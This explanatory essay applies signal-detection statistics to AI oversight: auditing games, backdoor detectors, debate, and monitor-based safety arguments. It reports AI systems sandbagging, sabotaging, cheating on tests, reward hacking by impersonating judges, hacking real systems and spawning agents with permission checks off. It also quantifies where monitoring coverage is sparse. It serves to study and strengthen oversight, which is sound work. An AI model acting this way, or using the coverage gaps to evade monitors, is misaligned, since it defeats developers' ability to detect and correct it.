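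Spot checks are less reliable when cheating is clustered. Suppose 2% of a company's agents cheat, and a reviewer reads the work of 100 agents. If the cheating agents are scattered at random, the reviewer has a 13% chance of finding none of them. If agents work in teams of 50 and every member of a cheating team cheats, a reviewer who reads the work of two whole teams has a 96% chance of finding none.

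But clustering makes it easier to follow up an alarm. With Vaid's figures as base rates, a monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate has a precision of 97% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 48% for the others. Reviewers who confirm one cheat should look at its neighbours next.

In another of Vaid's experiments, cheating spread even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a hit rate of over 99%. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 also cheated, although the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected.

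Misbehaviour probably clusters more with some models and tasks than with others. All the agents in the networks used the same OpenAI model, and none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. In 84 trials, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and always reported the faulty test.

### The auditor's error rates

In an audit of whole models, each model is one case, even if the auditor reads two thousand transcripts from it. The auditor's hit rate is the share of bad models that it fails, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good models that it fails.

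Audit reports often give the rate of a model's behavior under audit rather than the auditor's error rate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives the share of simulated tasks in which a model clearly tried to weaken a control over itself. Measuring how often the auditor is wrong requires models whose true nature is already known.

Very few known-bad models exist, so researchers usually have to make them by training an ordinary model to misbehave and then to hide it. Human auditors can't examine the same model twice without already knowing the answer, as Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, and there are too few expert auditors for large samples. These models may also be too easy to catch. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) note in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that no existing test model reliably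 evades audits by strategy, as a capable model with bad aims might.

Good models are much easier to come by, but several of the best-known experiments left them out.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group prepares a model and another tries to find out what, if anything, is wrong with it. Anthropic ran a prominent one in 2025, using a model it had trained to exploit flaws in how answers were scored and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the aim.

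All four teams examined the same model, so their success rate of three out of four shows how much auditors differ but very little about the hit rate, or how often they would catch other bad models. The game included no clean model, so it has no false-alarm rate.

Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent, which succeeded in 13% of runs. A version that pooled the findings of many runs succeeded 42% of the time. Ten independent runs would include at least one success 75% of the time. If Anthropic pooled ten or more, either the runs tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling step often failed to select the right answer. Anthropic reports that the agent tended to fixate on an early guess in single runs.

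Two other Anthropic agents did better at different jobs. One is told which behaviour to look for and builds a test for it, and 88% of its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The other searches for any worrying behaviour and found seven of ten planted ones. It also produces many suspicious transcripts that a person has to read, and Anthropic does not report how many are false alarms.

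The UK AI Security Institute's game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), did include clean models. A red team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that didn't. It gave two of the clean models odd habits and padded the third, a small model, to make it look larger. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

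| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean, a padded small model | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the team caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three clean models. It wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. In phase two it again caught one sandbagger, but a different one, and accused two of the three clean models. Youden's index was therefore −0.5 in the first phase and −0.17 in the second.

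The probabilities also give an AUROC, by the method Hanley and McNeil used for CT scans. Pairing each of the two sandbaggers with each of the three clean models gives six pairs. The sandbagger had the higher probability in two pairs in phase one and in three and a half in phase two, counting a tie as half. The AUROC rose from 0.33 to 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved clean models as well, so an auditor who treats any improvement as proof of sandbagging will raise false alarms. The team ran out of time to train Yew or to try the method on the hacking tasks, where Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have exposed Oak.

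These rates are very uncertain, and Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate error rates from so few models and a single blue team. The red team also designed the clean models to look suspicious, so an auditor should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary clean models.

The most encouraging result is from Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two clean versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of staged situations, and a human auditor, given two hours to judge the models, classified all five correctly.

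Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually scored the incriminating transcripts correctly, but it then averaged the scores, which hid the evidence. If ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.04. Adding log-likelihood ratios, as Wald's test does, would have preserved the evidence, because one transcript in which a model writes about its "hidden goal" to sabotage Anthropic can outweigh a great many bland ones. The human auditor achieved a similar effect by reading the highest-scoring transcripts first.

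The saboteurs in this game did not try to hide from the audit. But the game was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the clean versions behaved worse than Anthropic's released Claude models. Treutlein and colleagues say the average scores would have been enough to distinguish all three saboteurs from a released model.

### Benchmarks of models with planted behaviours

Five models are too few to compare auditing methods, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, into four models, using a different combination of training methods for each model. An AI agent investigates a model and submits ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and it succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool.

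All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so AuditBench does not measure a false-alarm rate. Allowing ten guesses is also generous. The agent did not know the list of behaviours, but somebody who did could name ten of the 14 without looking at the model and succeed 71% of the time.

One of the tools alters a model's internal activations to make it more honest, but models altered this way often confessed to faults they didn't have. Clean models would reveal this problem directly, because such a confession from one would be a false alarm. In AuditBench, the problem showed up only indirectly, when the agent followed false leads and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

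The hit rate also depends on how researchers made the bad models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model in AuditBench and 22.2% on the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that auditors of models with planted medical biases succeed much more often when a model's outputs tend to state its bias (a correlation of 0.79). A model whose outputs never state its bias would presumably be harder to catch than most of these.

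In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) paired each of five bad models with a similarly trained clean one. The bad models misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard prompting tricks drew out the bad behaviour equally often from both members of each pair, so the tricks' J was about zero. In AuditBench, where every model is bad, any behaviour these tricks drew out would have counted as a success.

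Kane and colleagues then trained each model on blatant examples of the behaviour while letting only a small share of its parameters change. Models that already had the behaviour learned from these examples faster. When 5% of the parameters could change, this difference in speed separated all five pairs. It also separated seven AuditBench models from the clean model they were made from. But the auditor has to suspect roughly the right behaviour in advance, and nobody has yet tested the method in a realistic audit.

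Prasanna and colleagues trained new models to imitate AuditBench's secretive ones. When asked directly, the imitators confessed in 65% of answers on average, compared with 22% for the originals. The team also tested the method on a clean model, whose imitators falsely confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time, but to each of the other two 16.5% of the time. An auditor should therefore require more confessions before concluding that a model has either of those two behaviours.

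As with monitors, a false-alarm rate measured on one set of clean cases may not hold for another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on a planted behaviour. The detector's threshold was the highest score among a set of clean models. When the test included clean models trained at a different speed, the detector flagged two of six. Rescaling the scores removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 models with backdoors.

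### What a clean audit shows

A clean audit multiplies the odds that a model is bad by (1 − H)/(1 − F), where H and F are the auditor's hit rate and false-alarm rate over models. Suppose the developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being bad, so the odds are 1 to 9. If the auditor catches 80% of bad models and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, a clean audit multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. The odds fall to about 1 to 40, a probability of 2.4%. The table gives the result for other hit rates with the same false-alarm rate.

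| Auditor's hit rate | Chance that the model is bad after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

If the auditor with the 80% hit rate failed the model instead, the chance that it is bad would rise to 47%.

The hit rate is the hardest number to estimate. The auditor in the game run by Treutlein and colleagues caught all three saboteurs, but that result is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 37%. At that rate, a clean audit would lower the probability only from 10% to 7.2%.

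If an auditor does worse than chance, a clean verdict raises the odds that the model is sandbagging. At the error rates in the second phase of the UK game, a clean verdict would multiply those odds by (1/2)/(1/3), or 1.5. In the first phase, the only model that the blue team cleared was a sandbagger.

A single hit rate may also mask a large difference between kinds of bad model. Suppose the 10% consists of a 5% chance that the model misbehaves openly and a 5% chance that it hides its misbehaviour, and the auditor catches 95% of the first kind but only 20% of the second. After a clean audit, the chance of open misbehaviour falls from 5% to 0.3%, but the chance of hidden misbehaviour falls only to 4.7%.

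Repeating the audit helps only if a bad model might fail the next one. If one bad model in ten recognises every audit and behaves well throughout, and the auditor never fails a good model, then no number of clean audits can reduce the odds that a model is bad by more than a factor of ten. A 10% chance that the model is bad would never fall below 1.1%.

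## Weak judges and debate

A judge often knows less than the system it judges. Someone who couldn't write a proof may still notice a crude error in it, but a stronger model makes fewer crude errors and more subtle ones. The judge's d' therefore falls as the gap in ability between judge and model grows, and moving the threshold can't restore it. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for a weaker judge, either a person or a trusted but less capable model, to evaluate a stronger system reliably.

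Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, tries to raise d' by giving the judge better evidence. A typical version works like this:

1. A question has two possible answers, and two copies of a strong model each defend one of them.
2. Both write an argument, read the other's, and reply, usually for three rounds.
3. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.
4. If the developer is using debate for training, the debater whose answer won gets the reward.

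In a debate, the judge only has to check the flaw in a wrong answer after the opponent points it out, rather than find it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that debate works only if truthful arguments are systematically more persuasive to the judge. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer. In most experiments, that answer is wrong half the time.

### From accuracy to d'

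Most debate experiments report how often the judge picks the right answer out of two. If the judge has no general preference for the first or second answer, this accuracy equals the AUROC, so the earlier formula for AUROC can be reversed:

d' = √2 × z(accuracy)

An accuracy of 60% gives a d' of 0.36, 76% gives 1.0 and 88% gives 1.7.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could show the judge quotations that a program had checked against the text.

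| Help for the judge | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% (d' = −0.1) | 60% (0.4) |
| Consultancy | 54% (0.1) | 78% (1.1) |
| Debate | 76% (1.0) | 88% (1.7) |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, a d' of 2.0, so debate gave the model judge about half the d' that reading the text would have. An accuracy of 88% corresponds to a d' of 1.7, and a monitor with that d' would catch only about a quarter of bad cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

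A misplaced threshold can't explain debate's gain over judges with no help, because both groups chose between the same two answers. It may explain part of the gain over consultancy, where the judge in effect accepts or rejects a single case. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that the AI judge in earlier work believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If that was the judge with 54% accuracy, it accepted about 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. Its d' was then about 0.5, and a neutral threshold would have raised its accuracy to 59%, still far below the 76% reached with debate.

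Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. This made judges more accurate with debaters and less accurate with consultants. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found the same result for debate using a calibrated judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* trains the judge for each format, which should prevent a badly placed threshold from skewing the comparison.

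### Human judges with prior beliefs

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two debaters or one consultant, all played by GPT-4o. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, or d' from 0.5 to 0.7, while consultancy left it at about 60%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views and 5 points among sceptics, though the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

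The paper reports the consultancy results separately for right and wrong consultants, which gives both error rates. People rejected 37% of wrong consultants and 16% of right ones, so they were too ready to believe the consultant. With the same d' and a neutral threshold, they would have been right 63% of the time instead of 60%. The threshold accounts for about three points of debate's ten-point lead, and most of the rest probably comes from better discrimination.

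A newer experiment has a similar main result but weaker evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated obscure scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and consultancy left it near 50%.

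The judges in the debate group started below chance, so random guessing would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. The percentages imply 92 judges, which makes the final accuracy uncertain by about ten points either way, so it could be no better than chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65% accuracy. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no improvement.

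The same debates had mixed effects on model judges:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% (d' = 1.5) | 90% (1.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% (1.5) | 79% (1.1) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% (0.8) | 48% (−0.1) |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but the drop for Gemma is too large for that. A small model may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad but fluent one. Carro and colleagues also gave some judges a true or false belief about the topic in their instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate slightly raised accuracy among judges given the true belief and lowered it from 13% to 8% among those given the false one. Each group moved towards the belief it had been given, so debate changed the judges' bias and did not improve their discrimination.

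### Critics and model judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) has the best published data for separating discriminability from the threshold. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its answer. In the debate version, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. Unlike Khan's judges, it could see the whole problem.

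The paper gives each type of error as a share of all answers. Dividing by the shares of wrong and right answers gives the hit rate (the share of wrong answers rejected) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right answers rejected).

| Debater and judge | Hits and false alarms without a critic | With a critic | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 39%, 5% | 67%, 5% | 1.4 → 2.1 |
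| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 51%, 1% | 78%, 0% | 2.2 → 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 30%, 4% | 53%, 1% | 1.2 → 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 58%, 7% | 58%, 5% | 1.7 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62%, 16% | 57%, 12% | 1.3 → 1.4 |

In the first three pairs, the critic clearly raised discriminability. If the first judge had reached a 67% hit rate just by lowering its threshold, its false-alarm rate would have risen to about 17%, but it stayed at 5%. In the last pair, both rates fell while d' hardly changed, so the critic mainly made the judge readier to accept answers. The Gemini and Claude figures are rough because they come from about 120 puzzles with between zero and three false alarms in each condition. (For Gemini with a critic, the calculation counts zero false alarms as half of one.)

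Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. The critic helped in one case where a program was supposed to refuse impossible requests, but its test for them was too lenient. On its own, the judge ran the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct limit, the judge wrote a new input, saw the program fail and rejected it. In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero, but this didn't help. The gpt-oss judge replied, incorrectly, that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved it with 99% confidence.

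Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. The critic's benefit depends on how weak the judge is. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a 122-billion-parameter one reduced the benefit from 14 points to 3 on the paper's main score, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt halved the benefit.

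Supporters of debate need a harder test than this one. The first critic's own verdicts had a d' of 2.3, slightly above the judge's 2.1, so a developer could have used the critic's verdicts instead of the judge's. That would be unwise if the critic might lie, but here nobody told it to defend a false position. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a commenter objected that the setup looked like a grader with extra scaffolding instead of adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial.

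Very weak judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong models worked through their disagreement step by step, and the judge checked the result. For one pair of models, this method beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger judges.

### Debate during training

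A judge that discriminates well at first may get worse once a model trains against it, as graders often do. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also wrote a critique for the judge to read, and its critiques earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution.

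Without the critic, the model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Its solutions began to include comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions had them. With the critic, the judge's verdicts kept roughly the same accuracy for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

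In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the first model reply to the critique helped the judge stay accurate, even though both sides bluffed and used capital letters.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which depends on both d' and the threshold. Because the judge voted eight times on each solution, the share of votes against a solution could serve as a score. An ROC curve from each stage of training would then show whether d' or the threshold had changed.

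### Modelling the human judge

The experiments with people contain similar unused evidence. Rahman and Carro both asked judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Combining answers with confidence gives a scale from "certainly the first answer" to "certainly the second", which is enough to draw ROC curves for before and after the debate. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy in Carro's pooled data, where accuracy was 61% overall and 75% among the 28% of judgments with a confidence of at least 85.

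Researchers use signal detection theory to study people who make decisions with AI help. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) finds that two ways of presenting the AI's help can produce equal accuracy but different thresholds, and that expertise doesn't prevent this shift in threshold. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people could barely tell whether a debater was exploiting a bias (d' was at most about 0.3).

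One proposal for human debate judges would measure d' within a single debate. The judge would rate the truth of every smaller claim the debaters make, state their confidence in each rating, and then pick a winner. Each claim counts as a trial, so a debate with twenty claims yields twenty data points instead of one. The proposal also uses meta-d', the d' that an ideal judge would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as the real judge's. Dividing meta-d' by d' shows how well judges know when they are right. A separate model would flag claims likely to exploit a human bias, and the experimenters would remove those claims or show them with a warning.

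Scoring a judge on each claim in a debate could show why the judge went wrong, but nobody seems to have tried it. Claims in the same debate are not independent, so twenty of them provide less information than twenty debates. Somebody would also have to establish which claims are true. And a debater can mislead with true claims by leaving something out, so a judge with a high d' for single claims could still pick the wrong winner.

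### Oversight as a game with ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI that tries to get past it. They give each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role, on the scale that chess players use. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / [1 + 10^((AI's rating − overseer's rating)/400)]

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance of success, a 400-point advantage gives 91% and a 400-point disadvantage gives 9%. The researchers relate these ratings to general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In their model, a system's rating in a game stays flat while the system is too weak to play, rises linearly with its general ability, and flattens once it has mastered the game. Oversight success therefore changes smoothly with the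 capability gap, except at the points where a rating starts or stops rising.

| Game | Overseer's task | Success when the AI is 400 points ahead in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

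The success rates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the final AI is 600 points ahead in general ability, each of those points is worth one point in the game, and an overseer has a 600-point advantage over an AI of equal ability. The overseer then has a 50% chance of success in a single step. With two steps of 300 points, each has an 85% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 72%. Three steps raise the overall chance to 75%. Beyond three, the overall chance falls because the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier steps. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, one step is best, but it succeeds only 3% of the time.

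A judge who picked sides at random would win Debate half the time, so the 51.7% success rate that makes it look like the safest game in the table is barely better than chance. If the 51.7% comes from a single step, it corresponds to a d' of 0.06. More encouragingly, better judges won more often but better debaters did not, at least on the main set of questions. In Backdoor Code, the AI's rating rose faster than the overseer's because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, and the working ones were no harder to detect.

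A rating also leaves out false alarms. In Wargames, the overseer wins whenever the AI fails to escape, even if the overseer also blocks all useful work. A single number may not be enough to describe a player's skill. Khan and colleagues found that debaters had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and that their ratings changed with the judge. Ratings would describe skill even less well if players beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of this when they matched earlier and later versions of their debaters.

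Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they told models to deceive instead of training them to, and that the steps of a real chain may not be independent. Even with better ratings, an overseer that wins its game by finding a backdoor does not make the model that wrote the backdoor trustworthy enough to oversee the next model in the chain.

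## Safety arguments that use error rates

A developer who argues that a model is safe because monitors watch it has to show more than that misbehaviour is detectable. With error rates, the yes-or-no argument becomes an argument with four premises:

1. The model will make at most n bad attempts in a given period.
2. At the threshold in use, the overseers flag at least a share H of the acts that the model would choose.
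3. The developer responds to every alarm in time to prevent the harm.
4. A missed attempt does at most an amount h of harm.

If all four are true, the expected harm in that period is at most

n × (1 − H) × h

H is a share of all attempts, including any that no overseer sees. If the developer responds in time to only a share R of the correct alarms, 1 − H becomes 1 − HR.

### A worked case

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions in a month, ten of which are bad attempts, and the monitor has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags eight of the attempts and about 10,000 harmless actions. At ten minutes per alarm, the reviews take nearly 1,700 hours, or full-time work for about ten people. The other two attempts get through. If each can do at most $10,000 of damage, the expected harm is at most $20,000.

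The table shows what happens when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Alarms | Attempts that get through | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,008 | 2 | $20,000 |
| 1,000 attempts instead of 10 | 10,799 | 200 | $2 million |
| Hit rate of 40% | 10,004 | 6 | $60,000 |
| Hit rate of 99% | 10,010 | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| False-alarm rate of 1%, same ten reviewers | 100,008 | 9.2 | $92,000 |
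| Up to $1 million of damage per miss | 10,008 | 2 | $2 million |

The false-alarm rate affects premise 3, although it does not appear in the formula. Ten people can review only a tenth of 100,000 alarms. If they pick at random, they will reach an average of fewer than one of the eight correct alarms.

A monitor that caught nothing would multiply the harm by only five, because at most ten attempts can get through. The estimates of how many attempts the model makes and how much damage a miss can do could each be wrong by a factor of 100 or more, so the argument depends mostly on premises 1 and 4. Improving the monitor may still be the easiest way to reduce the harm, since raising the hit rate from 80% to 99% cuts it by 95%.

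### Objections to the premises

It is hard to predict how many bad attempts a model will make, because the rate depends so much on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of 481 million transcripts from tests and training that found four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, a rate below one in 100 million. Neither rate is a good guide to ordinary coding work.

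A developer can reply that confirmed alarms and the hit rate together give a rough estimate of the number of attempts. At a hit rate of 80%, a month without a confirmed attempt probably means one attempt at most. But if the true hit rate is 5%, the same month is compatible with as many as 58 attempts. Overestimating the hit rate therefore undermines premise 1 as well as premise 2.

Premise 2 can also fail if a model picks acts that the overseer tends to miss, so a cautious developer would use the lowest hit rate among the acts that could do serious harm. Attempts may also bypass the overseer completely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Their hit rate on this traffic was zero, however well they did in tests.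 The same setting also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, but Anthropic later scanned the stored conversations and found no sign of worrying misuse. A developer can guard against such gaps by regularly sending planted bad cases along every route that real traffic takes. The share that raises an alarm measures coverage and hit rate together.

A correct alarm doesn't prevent harm until somebody acts on it. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to an OpenAI report on an agent that contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. In a test of the monitor, this would count as a hit, yet the agent had almost three hours to do harm. A developer can partly fix this by automatically pausing the agent at each alarm, but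 every false alarm then interrupts useful work. Without automatic pausing, R should include only the alarms that people act on before the agent could do the damage.

Premise 4 is hardest to defend for the worst outcomes, since nobody knows what a stolen copy of a powerful model might do. For ordinary work, a developer can limit the damage with backups, spending caps and narrow permissions. These limits help only if the agents have the permissions the developer thinks they have. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the security side of that report, describes an incident on one of the company's computing clusters. Old instructions led an agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitor was watching, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes, but can't confirm,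 that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs.

### Recoverable and irreversible harm

If damage can be undone, catching one attempt is often sufficient, because the developer can then withdraw the model, look for earlier attempts and repair what they did. With a hit rate of H, an average of (1 − H)/H attempts get through before the first one is caught. At a hit rate of 80%, a developer who stops the model at the first confirmed attempt can therefore expect 0.25 misses in the worked case instead of two.

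Irreversible harm is different because a single successful attempt may be enough to cause it. With the same monitor, the first attempt has a 20% chance of success. If the developer keeps using the model after catching it, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success.

Suppose the developer wants the chance of an irreversible disaster to stay below one in 10,000. If the monitor's hit rate is 80% and the developer stops the model at the first catch, the chance that the model ever attempts to cause such a disaster has to be below one in 2,000. If the developer can't show that, it needs a higher hit rate, up to 99.99%, and demonstrating 99.99% would take about 30,000 independent test cases without a miss. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards can't stop the first attempt, however high its hit rate.

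### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its safety argument partly on monitoring. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2, and rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic raised the rating mainly because of the UK institute's hacking exercise, although it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

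The report breaks the risk down into the probability that a model is misaligned in some way, the harm expected if it is, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. These factors closely resemble n, h and 1 − HR. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the breakdown as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the factors.

Claim 5.1 of the report deals with reversible harm from Anthropic's own use of its models. It rests on four premises: a model would have to make many attempts, many of them would occur in monitored traffic, the monitors would probably flag at least one, and Anthropic would then probably prevent the harm. The table compares the report's case with these premises.

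| Premise | What the report offers | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" | Judgement, based on tests and experience with earlier models |
| Hit rate | The share of each kind of traffic that monitors read, and the claim that they would probably flag at least one attempt | Coverage and judgement, with an appendix on tests of the monitors |
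| Response in time | About 50 cases a week go to human reviewers, who would probably stop the harm | A count and a judgement |
| Harm per miss | Separate claims for reversible and irreversible harm | Judgement |

The coverage figures are the most useful of these because they can be used to calculate the chance of detection. Anthropic's monitors read all internal traffic of some kinds and a small random sample of other kinds. The last column below shows how many attempts a model would have to make for a 95% chance that the monitors flag at least one. It assumes that the monitors have one chance to read each attempt and flag 80% of those they read.

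| Internal traffic | Share that monitors read | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent programs | 100% | 2 |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | 14 |
| Other output with extended reasoning and tool use | 5% | 74 |
| Other traffic with tool use | 0.2% | about 1,900 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently | about 19,000 |

"Many attempts" can therefore mean two or 19,000. In the first three rows, Claim 5.1 looks reasonable for a model that has to keep trying. In the last two, a model could probably do a great deal before a monitor detected it. According to the same blog post, the cybersecurity incidents behind the higher rating all occurred in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%.

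The calculation underestimates the chance of catching long attempts. If an attempt takes 100 actions and each has a 0.2% chance of being sampled, the monitors read at least one action in 18% of attempts. About 20 attempts would then be enough, provided that each action looks suspicious by itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that offline monitoring has since expanded to cover most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

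Reviewers can read 50 cases a week with care, so premise 3 is unlikely to fail because of overload. But raising so few alarms requires a very strict threshold, which makes an 80% hit rate a demanding assumption. Suppose the monitors check five million items a week. Fifty alarms would then be 0.001% of the total, and nearly all of them could be false. At that false-alarm rate, a monitor with a d' of 3 would catch 10% of bad acts and one with a d' of 4 would catch 40%. Catching 80% would take a d' of 5.1, though the normal model is only a rough guide this far out in the tails.

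Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem, because Claude models had broken into real systems during tests without anyone at the company noticing. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old transcripts after events at OpenAI. That review covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts that should have been included. Staff found a fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first stage that used little compute picked out the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

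A search that finds all four of four known incidents could still have a true hit rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. All four came from tests built by the same outside company, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble an incident nobody has found yet. The search is still much better evidence than coverage alone, because it shows the method works on real cases.

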